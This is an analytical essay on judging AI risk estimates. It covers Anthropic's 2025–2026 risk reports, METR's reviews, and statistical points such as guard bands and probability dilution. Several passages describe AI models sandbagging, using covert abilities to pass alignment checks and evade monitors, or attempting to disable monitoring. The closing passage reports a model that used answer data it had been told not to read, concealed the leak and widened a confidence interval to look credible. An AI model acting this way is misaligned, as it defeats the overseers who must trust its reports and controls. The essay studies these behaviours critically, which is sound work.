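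The best available substitute is to study precursors, events that complete part of the path to a disaster. After the Lewis review recommended this, analysts searched US reactor records from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 significant precursors. For each one they estimated the probability $p_i$ that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. If $T$ is the total operating time, the estimated accident rate is

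$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i$$

The result was 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the 1975 study's central estimate. Industry analysts thought this was far too high, and a few events, including Three Mile Island, accounted for most of it. Still, the method replaced part of a theoretical calculation with data from actual events.

In an invented AI example, a developer finds 20 attempts to disable monitoring in 10 million agent sessions, all of which a second control stopped. It estimates a 5% chance that the second control would fail and a 1% chance that serious harm would follow. The expected rate is

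$$\frac{20\times0.05\times0.01}{10^7}=10^{-9}$$

or one serious event per billion sessions. Of the three factors, the developer has observed only the 20 attempts. It can measure the second by planting attacks and seeing how many get past the control. The third is a judgement, and if it were 10% instead of 1%, the total would be ten times higher. The multiplication also assumes that the attempts most likely to defeat the control aren't the ones most likely to cause serious harm, which is doubtful for a capable model.

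Near misses can mislead people too. On several flights before the *Challenger* accident, hot gas partly burned through rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters. Feynman reported that NASA described erosion a third of the way through a seal as a "safety factor of three", although the design allowed for no erosion. Managers grew more confident with each safe return, even though the damage should have worried them. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted a blocked sabotage attempt only as proof that its controls work.

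Precursors are most useful for harms that have to pass several barriers and leave traces on the way, such as break-ins by agents that pursue an assigned task too aggressively. They are much less useful for a model that waits until it expects to succeed, because it might produce no near misses before a serious incident. A developer that forecasts minor incidents very accurately has earned some trust in those forecasts, but this record supports its catastrophe estimate only to the extent that minor incidents and catastrophes share causes. For a model that hides its intentions, they may share very few.

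## A worked review: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's replies

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published several assessments of the catastrophic risk from its own models, and METR reviewed most of them. In date order, the series shows a rating that stayed the same for months and then rose, so a reader can ask what caused the change.

### The pilot and the first "very low"

Bowman and colleagues' pilot report estimated "sabotage risk", the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft on 20 August 2025, so the evidence is mostly about that summer. The systems and the period are clear enough, but the harm is much harder to observe. An action in 2025 might contribute to a catastrophe years later, even if no one saw any harm that summer.

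Anthropic also applied the rating to future models within a stated scope. This is a modelling choice, since a new model within that scope is rated "very low" before anyone has tested it. A reviewer should look closely at the conditions that define the scope, because they are used in place of evidence about those models.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had reservations about the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials, and Anthropic revised its report during the review. Revising was sensible, but it meant that readers couldn't easily tell how good the case had been before METR saw it. METR dealt with this well the following year by publishing two versions of its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one for the 11 February text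 and one for the 3 March text, with an appendix on how they differed (METR, 2026).

In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It found several of the supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for some weeks. Those weeks of use are real evidence against frequent or clumsy sabotage, which somebody would probably have noticed, but only weak evidence against sabotage by a model that waits for a good opportunity. Evidence from public use also can't be part of the case for releasing a model, because it comes after the release, and it doesn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally.

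### Sixteen answers about automated research

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered automated research and development (R&D). The concern is that a model able to do research without people could advance dangerous technologies, including AI itself, faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the rating was based mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

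The lowest answer the staff could give was "unlikely", which covered every probability under 50%. Five people initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. One person never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that as a no, which METR called a miscount.

Suppose that all five follow-ups cleared up genuine misunderstandings, and leave out the missing answer. That gives 15 people who all chose "unlikely". If they were a random sample of staff, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would choose a higher answer is

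$$1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 18\%$$

If the five original answers are used instead, the share is 5 in 16, or 31%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 14% to 56%. So the result depends heavily on whether the follow-ups corrected mistakes or persuaded people to change their minds.

Even the 18% is a bound on the share of staff who hold an opinion, not on the probability that the opinion is right, since all 16 work at the same company and may be wrong for the same reasons. The opinion is also weak, because someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could automate research would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. With those options, no set of answers could have supported "very low". Anthropic could still have reached that rating by arguing that automated research would rarely lead to a catastrophe, but the survey didn't provide that argument.

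Checking a surprising answer is reasonable, but following up only with people who gave worrying answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. Someone who ticked "unlikely" by accident stays in the count. Anthropic could have avoided this by following up with everyone, ideally through an interviewer who didn't know the original answers.

METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse options and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had missed part of the threat, because AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR recommended a larger sample, finer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. For instance, if 60 people answered and none chose a higher option,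 the 18% bound would fall to 5%, and an option for "under 1%" would make their answers far more informative.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The evaluations are the stronger evidence because the model could have done well on them, which would have counted against the rating. The lack of reports is also evidence, because many outside organisations were using Opus 4.6 and had good reason to publicise such a success.

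The rating was probably right, but the report didn't show that it was, because Anthropic could easily have got the same survey answers about a more dangerous model.

### How the August report adds up the risk

The August report covers the period up to 15 July 2026 and is much more explicit about its reasoning. Its most capable models were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings divides the possible harm into three parts:

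$$R=R_{\text{covered}}+R_{\text{uncovered}}+R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The first part of the sum is harm through the pathways Anthropic analysed, the second is harm through pathways it didn't analyse, and the third is harm from misalignment that somebody deliberately put into a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the sum with eight numbered claims, and the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the notation.

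Most of the claims concern the covered pathways. In simplified form, that term is

$$R_{\text{covered}}\approx(H_{\text{known}}+H_{\text{context}})(1-m_1)+P_{\text{pervasive}}H_{\text{pervasive}}(1-m_2)$$

$H_{\text{known}}$ is the expected harm from bad tendencies that Anthropic has already found, and $H_{\text{context}}$ is the expected harm from undiscovered tendencies that appear only in some situations. $P_{\text{pervasive}}$ is the probability of severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects the model's behaviour generally, and $H_{\text{pervasive}}$ is the harm it would do if nothing stopped it. The two $m$s are the chances that safeguards such as monitoring prevent the harm.

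| Claim | What Anthropic concludes | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Most of the other factors |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | $H_{\text{known}}$ |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | $P_{\text{pervasive}}$ |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | $H_{\text{context}}$ |
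| 5 | Safeguards are likely to stop harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | $m_1$ |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from pervasive misalignment | $m_2$ |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | $R_{\text{uncovered}}$ |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | $R_{\text{engineered}}$ |

The layout is useful because it makes the argument easy to criticise. Claim 6, for example, is openly modest. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the safeguards reduce the harm from a thoroughly misaligned model by a factor of only 2.5, so the reassurance about such a model has to come from claims 1 and 3.

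Claim 3 is stronger than any of the arguments under it. Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe pervasive misalignment. It says that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while the training these models received and experiments with deliberately adversarial training each make it "somewhat unlikely". From the four together, Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely".

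Whether they should depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If each reason is separate evidence and the reviewer starts from even odds, the combined odds are

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.35}{0.65}\times\frac{0.35}{0.65}\times\frac{0.20}{0.80}\approx0.018$$

or a probability of about 1.8%, which many people would call very unlikely. If the reasons share a flaw, the combined figure could be little better than the 20% from the best of them. They could well share one. Anthropic's experience with earlier models consists largely of tests and monitoring, and a misaligned model that could get through this year's alignment assessment might have had predecessors that got through last year's.

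For the pathways it doesn't cover, Anthropic makes a single claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient. The risk from these pathways can't be calculated from test results, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating the claim separately instead of leaving it out. But the overall risk estimate can't be more certain than this claim.

### If the models can hide more than Anthropic thinks

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls claim 1 the most important. A covert capability is an ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview looked at several, including reasoning that a model doesn't write down, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. A model that is good at these could pass the alignment assessment that claim 3 relies on and get past the monitoring that claims 5 and 6 rely on.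 It would also be more likely to succeed at whatever it attempted. So if claim 1 fails, several factors get worse together, as the experts' correlated errors did in the model of cyberattacks.

The size of the effect is easiest to see with invented figures for the pervasive term.

| Factor | Without strong covert capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of undiscovered pervasive misalignment | 1% | 3% |
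| Chance that safeguards fail | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that the model then causes a catastrophe | 1% | 20% |
| Product | 0.003% | 0.48% |

No row changes by more than a factor of 20, but the product rises by a factor of 160. The risk then depends mostly on the chance that claim 1 is wrong. An analyst who overlooked the connection might average each factor over the two cases and then multiply the averages.

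| Chance of strong covert capabilities | Correct risk | Risk from multiplying the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.027% | 0.007% |
| 10% | 0.051% | 0.012% |
| 30% | 0.15% | 0.048% |
| 50% | 0.24% | 0.12% |

A 5% chance of strong covert capabilities accounts for about nine-tenths of the correct total, so halving the risk in the other case would lower the total by only 5%. Raising that chance to 30%, which somebody might still call "unlikely", would increase the total more than fivefold, even with every other input unchanged.

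Claim 1 is also hard to test. Evaluators measure covert capabilities by asking a model to do something without getting caught, and a model could fail on purpose to hide its ability. Two of the four limitations Anthropic lists for its argument are that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

Safeguards can also fail when a model isn't trying to hide anything, as with the Mythos 5 break-in that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed. A reviewer should therefore lower $m_1$ and $m_2$ somewhat even if claim 1 is true.

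Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, and the report includes that review. A capable model may well find mistakes in a long argument, but its approval is much weaker evidence, because a misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve of an argument that Claude is safe.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic wrote in August that the existing evidence could still plausibly support a misalignment rating of "very low", but it raised the rating to "low". These positions can be consistent, because people can trust an argument less than before even when it leads to the same estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems.

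The formula for flawed arguments shows how this can raise the total risk. Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in 100,000, but the risk is 1% if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then about one in 9,000 if the chance of a flaw is 1%, and about one in 2,000 if it is 5%.

So the change was mainly one of judgement. More capable models are a good reason to trust an old argument less. A company also has little to gain from making its own products look riskier, so a judgement that does so deserves more trust than one that makes them look safer. But readers can't tell from the change of one word how much more likely Anthropic thought a flaw had become, or which claim it had come to doubt.

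The break-ins did not cause the change. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July and published the report on 14 August, but the rating describes the position on 15 July, about a week before the search that found them began. The UK AI Security Institute's report on Mythos 5 also came out after 15 July. All of these incidents are evidence for the next rating, and a reviewer who read the August rating as a response to them would count them twice.

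Another rating in the August report did change because of a discovery. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block answers that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on the contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons for the worse. The old rating had assumed that the classifiers were running, and the mistake was found because somebody checked that assumption. More monitoring data from conversations where the classifiers did work would not have exposed it.

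For automated R&D, Anthropic rated the risk as "low" in August and was less confident than before, because its models had begun to saturate the task-based tests. Saturated tests provide less evidence, so uncertainty should grow. ai.rud.is describes the rating as unchanged, but METR, which reviewed the February report in detail, says the earlier rating was "very low". Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research between the two reports, so the ratings don't measure risk against quite the same standard.

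### METR's October and November reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk "low", mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

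That last doubt matters more than the agreement. If the method would probably return "low" for a dangerous model too, the rating has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and readers learn little from it. METR's agreement is still some evidence, because it is based on a separate judgement about capabilities. But Anthropic's claim 1 also depends on a judgement about capabilities, so the two opinions could easily be wrong together.

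An agreement based on limited capability also goes out of date quickly. A model with good values might keep them as it became more capable, and good safeguards might work on several generations of models, but an argument based on missing abilities fails once a new model has them. Jurkovic and colleagues' conclusion about July's models is therefore weak evidence about any later model, and readers shouldn't extend it the way Anthropic extended its 2025 rating.

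In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The disagreement about the threshold appears to depend on a factor of two.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would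 have been more informative.

METR is right about the wording. If the best estimate were 1.97 with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 (an invented figure), there would be a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would lower this chance, but not enough to justify an unqualified "not yet". The public version introduced false precision by turning an uncertain estimate close to a threshold into a definite statement about which side it was on. The private version shows that Anthropic knew about the uncertainty it left out.

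METR published its own measurements on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

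That interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR judged overall that neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising, a range that is rightly wider than the statistical interval.

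METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed its threshold, because Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI speeds up its research compared with working without AI. METR compared the growth of benchmark scores with an earlier period, when staff already had some help from AI, and other causes could have contributed to the increase. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress is exactly twice as fast and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast, so the same data can be above or below a threshold of two depending on which quantity the threshold describes. METR's figure also describes October, while the August report describes July.

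In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence of how quickly the models improve. People can write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish, so even honest answers may have little to do with the pace of improvement.

### What the reviewers could see and publish

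METR's access varied widely between reviews. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that were missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. For the October review of the misalignment section, it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues call the result "relatively lightweight". They had a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than they would have formed from the public evidence alone, because they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

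Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and left its conclusions unchanged, which is believable given how critical the text is. A veto like this mainly makes the published reviews less reliable as a group. If a developer blocked an unfavourable review, the public might never learn that it existed, so a series of published reviews that agree with the developer could leave out others that didn't.

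On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for METR, which would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of the risk analyses.

For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models and weren't given the chance. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was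 free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

The reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review. But the redactions leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. "About twice as fast" is therefore best treated as an informed expert opinion, partly supported by a published benchmark analysis.

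METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's announcement lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, but an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to see the evidence can't be fully independent, however honest its staff are.

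### Evidence, definitions and judgements

Each change in the series had a main cause, though some had more than one.

| Change | Main cause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Five survey answers reconsidered after follow-up | Judgement | Anthropic chose whom to ask again |
| METR's acceptance of "very low" for automated R&D in February | Evidence | Tests after release could have shown a more capable model |
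| Opus 4.6 replaced by Mythos 5 and Model 2 as the most capable models | Definition | The rating describes different systems |
| New threshold for automated AI research | Definition | The standard changed |
| Misalignment risk raised to "low" | Judgement | The evidence could still plausibly support "very low" |
| Automated R&D risk raised to "low" | Evidence and definition | Old tests stopped being informative, and the models and threshold changed |
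| Earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened | Evidence | Anthropic found that filters had been off |
| METR's view that the July models may have crossed the threshold | Judgement | METR interpreted evidence that is mostly private |

Only one row, METR's acceptance of the February rating, involves evidence that made a reassuring claim more secure, and that evidence wasn't in Anthropic's report. The evidence in two other rows made the picture worse or less certain. This is to the August report's credit, because a company that wanted its ratings to look steadily better could have kept "very low" and cited its own arguments. Anthropic also disclosed errors that few outsiders could have found. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and an occasion when unmonitored agents had access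 to sensitive resources.

Some of these disclosures affect the eight claims. For example, the models' written reasoning affected their grades during training. If a model gets better grades when its reasoning looks acceptable, it may learn to write acceptable-looking reasoning whatever it is about to do, which would make that reasoning less useful to a monitor. A reviewer should therefore have less confidence in claims 5 and 6, and perhaps in claim 1.

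Anthropic could separate the causes in the two "low" rows by rating Opus 4.6 again with the August method and threshold. If Opus 4.6 still rated "very low", the newer models would account for the rise. If it rated "low", Anthropic would have been applying a stricter standard to much the same risk. The company already has the test results and transcripts, so this would take far less work than a new round of evaluations.

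## Writing the verdict: ranges, ratings and decision limits

After these checks, the reviewer has to tell someone who may not have read the analysis how much uncertainty remains. The wording matters because readers act on what they think it means.

### Words and numbers

In February 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro had "a fair chance of ultimate success". They had privately put the probability at about 30%, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017). The general who wrote the Joint Chiefs' report later said he had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". President Kennedy read the assessment as optimistic, according to *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, and the invasion failed at the Bay of Pigs that April.

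Many people would have read the phrase as Kennedy did. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that participants in a workshop run by the forecasting company Good Judgment took it to mean anything from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. The typical reader would therefore think success twice as likely as the Joint Chiefs did.

Writing "30%" alone would still not have made clear which outcome the probability referred to. The Joint Chiefs were favourable about the landing, but thought ultimate success depended on a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They were also assessing a landing near the town of Trinidad, and the planners later moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs.

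Readers can also take a phrase to mean a lower probability than the writer intended. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". According to Wharton, CIA analyst Sherman Kent had meant about 65%, but a State Department official had assumed a much lower figure. Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for using a few such phrases consistently, each with a clear meaning.

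Ratings of AI risk can also be ambiguous. In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low" but wrote in one summary that the risk "is low". Anthropic has since used "low" and "very low" as separate ratings, so a reader can't tell whether METR meant a slightly higher risk.

*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* found that rounding forecasts from a large tournament into a few verbal categories made them less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information. This is evidence against the main objection to numbers, which is that they make a guess look like a measurement. Many foreign policy specialists, according to the paper, consider explicit probabilities "unjustifiable detail". However, the tournament's forecasters soon learned the outcomes of the events they predicted, and their success doesn't show that anybody can distinguish a 0.1% risk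 of an AI catastrophe from a 0.01% one.

A reviewer can answer the objection by giving a rounded range and its source, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, mostly from expert judgement". Readers may not appreciate this. An article in a CIA journal quotes Richard Helms, a former CIA director, who accepted criticism of the agency for not acknowledging uncertainty but added that "for this consumers seldom show gratitude".

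### Likelihood and strength of evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses two scales to describe uncertainty. One gives likelihood words fixed ranges, so "very likely" means at least 90% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The other rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. American intelligence estimates also give a confidence level alongside a likelihood.

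Fixed definitions of probability words help only if readers know them. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) found that people interpreted the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, and that printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem.

The two scales measure different things. Suppose two reviewers both estimate that an agent fails in 1% of sessions. The first has little evidence and uses Beta(1, 99), while the second has ten times as much and uses Beta(10, 990). If both then see one failure in ten new sessions, the first reviewer's estimate rises to 1.8% and the second's to only 1.09%. Confidence in this sense describes how far an estimate would move if new evidence disagreed with it.

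If Anthropic had rated risk and confidence on separate scales, it could have kept its misalignment rating at "very low" in August and lowered only its confidence, which is close to how it explained the change. But "very low risk, low confidence" can leave a reader unsure what to do, so the reviewer should also give a total risk that accounts for the chance that the argument is flawed.

### Guard bands

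Many reviews end in a decision about whether a system is under a limit. Laboratories make such decisions constantly, and in Britain they must allow for uncertainty either directly or indirectly, as UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) explains. (UKAS is the body that accredits them.)

The metrologists' guide to these decisions is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also publishes. Under "simple acceptance", an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. If the value is right at the limit, there is a 50% chance that the decision is wrong. The guide's stricter alternative is a guard band, a safety margin inside the limit. The margin is usually the expanded uncertainty $U$, which is twice the standard uncertainty $u$. With an estimate $y$ and an upper limit $T$, the item passes only if

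$$y+U\le T$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, an item that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give an example of a decision with no guard band. An organisation's risk threshold for an AI system is 0.25, and tests and field data give a risk score of 0.18. They conclude that the system is acceptable for deployment because the score is below the threshold. They recommend confidence bounds elsewhere in the paper, but give no uncertainty for this score.

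Suppose that $U$ is 0.10, so $u$ is 0.05. The estimate plus its expanded uncertainty is then 0.28, and the system fails. The probability that it really is under the limit is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{T-y}{u}\right)=\Phi\left(\frac{0.25-0.18}{0.05}\right)=92\%$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. So the original decision would probably be right, but with an 8% chance of letting through a system that is over the limit. To pass, the developer would have to reduce the score to 0.15 or the expanded uncertainty to 0.07.

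A guard band causes evaluators to reject some safe systems. The table shows how often a system would pass if evaluators measured it many times with the same assumed uncertainty.

| True score | Passes under simple acceptance | Passes with the guard band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 0.18 | 92% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | 16% | 0.1% |

A system with a true score of 0.18 is safe by the organisation's own standard, but it would fail almost three times out of four. Better measurement makes these wrong failures less frequent. If $U$ were 0.04, the same system would pass 93% of the time.

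The right margin depends on how much worse it is to accept a dangerous system than to reject a safe one. If a system has an 8% chance of being over the limit, accepting it makes sense on average only if a wrong acceptance would be less than about 11 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The usual guard band corresponds to a ratio of about 43. For a possible catastrophe, the ratio could be far higher, which would justify a wider margin.

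A margin can also protect the party being judged. In OIML's example of a 100 km/h speed limit, police whose radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% would have to measure about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding. Similarly, a regulator who must prove danger before stopping a deployment needs a margin above the limit, while a developer who must prove safety before deploying needs a margin below it. A test result too close to the limit can therefore justify neither a ban nor a release.

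Guard bands in alignment claims give developers a reason to report a small uncertainty, and leaving a source out of the uncertainty budget is much easier than running better tests. A reviewer should therefore apply a guard band only after checking the reported uncertainty. The bell curve fits badly for failure rates close to zero, so there the reviewer can compare the limit with the upper end of a properly calculated range.

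### When ignorance looks like safety

A wide range counts against a system when there is a guard band, but in its favour in some other calculations, as satellite operators have found. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) is about "probability dilution", in which worse tracking data make a collision look less likely.

Suppose that two satellites have a combined radius of $R$ and that the best estimate of the distance between them at their closest approach is zero, a direct hit. If the error in their relative position has a standard deviation of $S$ in each direction, the computed probability of a collision is

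$$1-e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}$$

For a combined radius of 10 metres, this gives:

| Position error | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% |
| 100 m | 0.5% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% |

The best estimate in every row is a direct hit. The probability of collision falls because the satellites collide only if the true gap is under 10 metres, and poor data spread the probability over a much larger area. With a position error of 100 metres, the operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues note that errors of more than ten times the combined radius are normal.

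Lowering the alarm threshold helps, but a low threshold still misses collisions when the position error is large enough. A NASA team treated any computed collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when the position error was ten times the combined radius and 65% when it was twenty times. Above about 34 times, it would catch none.

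A wider spread of possible outcomes can mean more safety. If two satellites were certain to collide and one fired a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a stronger push would make a miss more likely. Recalculating the same orbits from worse data also widens the spread, but it doesn't make the satellites any safer because it moves neither of them.

Forecasts about AI can be diluted in the same way when the danger lies in a narrow window. In an invented example, a developer's best guess is that its models will gain a dangerous ability in the middle of the next quarter. If the standard deviation of the forecast is three months, the probability of this happening that quarter is 38%. If it is thirty months, the probability is 4%. A developer that understood its models less well would report a lower risk for the quarter and might put off its preparations.

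A wider range has a different effect when a risk score has to stay below a limit, because every value above the limit is dangerous. It moves the apparent probability of a violation toward 50%, raising it if the estimate is under the limit and lowering it if the estimate is over. With a limit of 0.25 and an estimate of 0.30, increasing the standard uncertainty from 0.02 to 0.20 lowers the probability of a violation from 99% to 60%.

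### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that something similar can happen in any ordinary Bayesian analysis of a continuous quantity. For any level of belief and any frequency below 100%, there is a false claim about the quantity's true value to which the analysis will assign at least that much belief at least that often. For example, there is a false claim to which it will assign at least 99% belief at least 95% of the time.

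The proof uses an interval around the true value, θ, so small that the posterior distribution will almost never put more than 1% of its probability there. The claim that θ lies outside the interval is false, but the posterior almost always gives it at least 99% probability. For example, if an agent's true failure rate is 1% and the posterior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the posterior can never put more than 2.7% of its probability between 0.99% and 1.01%. The analyst will therefore always be at least 97% sure that the rate is outside that range, although it is inside.

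The theorem can apply to claims that matter, even though nobody would normally ask about such an odd range. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) argues that small ranges can contain the truth and that their size is no reason to ignore them. In the satellite case, a claim about a small region matters a great deal. But the theorem proves only that affected claims exist, and *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) calls this a limitation because an analyst needs to know which claims they are. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the more extreme cases involve non-linear functions of several unknown quantities. AI risk models that multiply many uncertain factors fit this description, so they are worth checking.

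The strongest Bayesian reply is that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) accepts this, although it is otherwise critical of Bayesian probabilities. Suppose that a million pairs of satellites have an estimated gap of zero and a position error of 1,000 metres, and that all true gaps in the area really were equally common beforehand. About 50 pairs will then collide, so 0.005% is the correct probability, but an operator who ignores every probability below 0.044% will miss all 50 collisions.

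The Bayesian figure correctly describes how rare collisions are among such readings, but its critics are right that the method never warns of a coming collision. Similarly, if misaligned models are rare and always pass a test, most models that pass will be aligned, but the test will never catch a misaligned one. Satellite operators can estimate from past encounters how common close approaches are. AI developers have no comparable record of misaligned models, so their prior is mostly judgement.

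Statisticians have proposed ways to avoid dilution. Balch and colleagues suggest that operators draw a region of uncertainty around each satellite and move one if the regions overlap. Worse data make the regions larger, so operators are more cautious when they know less. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) describes another method, which doesn't treat confidence as an ordinary probability. In a simulation of satellites that would only just collide, the average confidence the method assigned to a collision stayed near 50% however poor the data were.

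A reviewer of AI claims can use this idea without choosing a side. The verdict should give the probability of harm and state whether the data were good enough to rule the harm out. "The probability is 0.005%, but the data are too poor to rule out a direct hit" is much harder to misread than the probability alone.

### An interval widened to look honest

An analyst can also choose a range for its effect on the reader. METR's Frontier Risk Report cites a case from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the figure without disclosing the leak, and deliberately widened the confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not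 implausibly tight".

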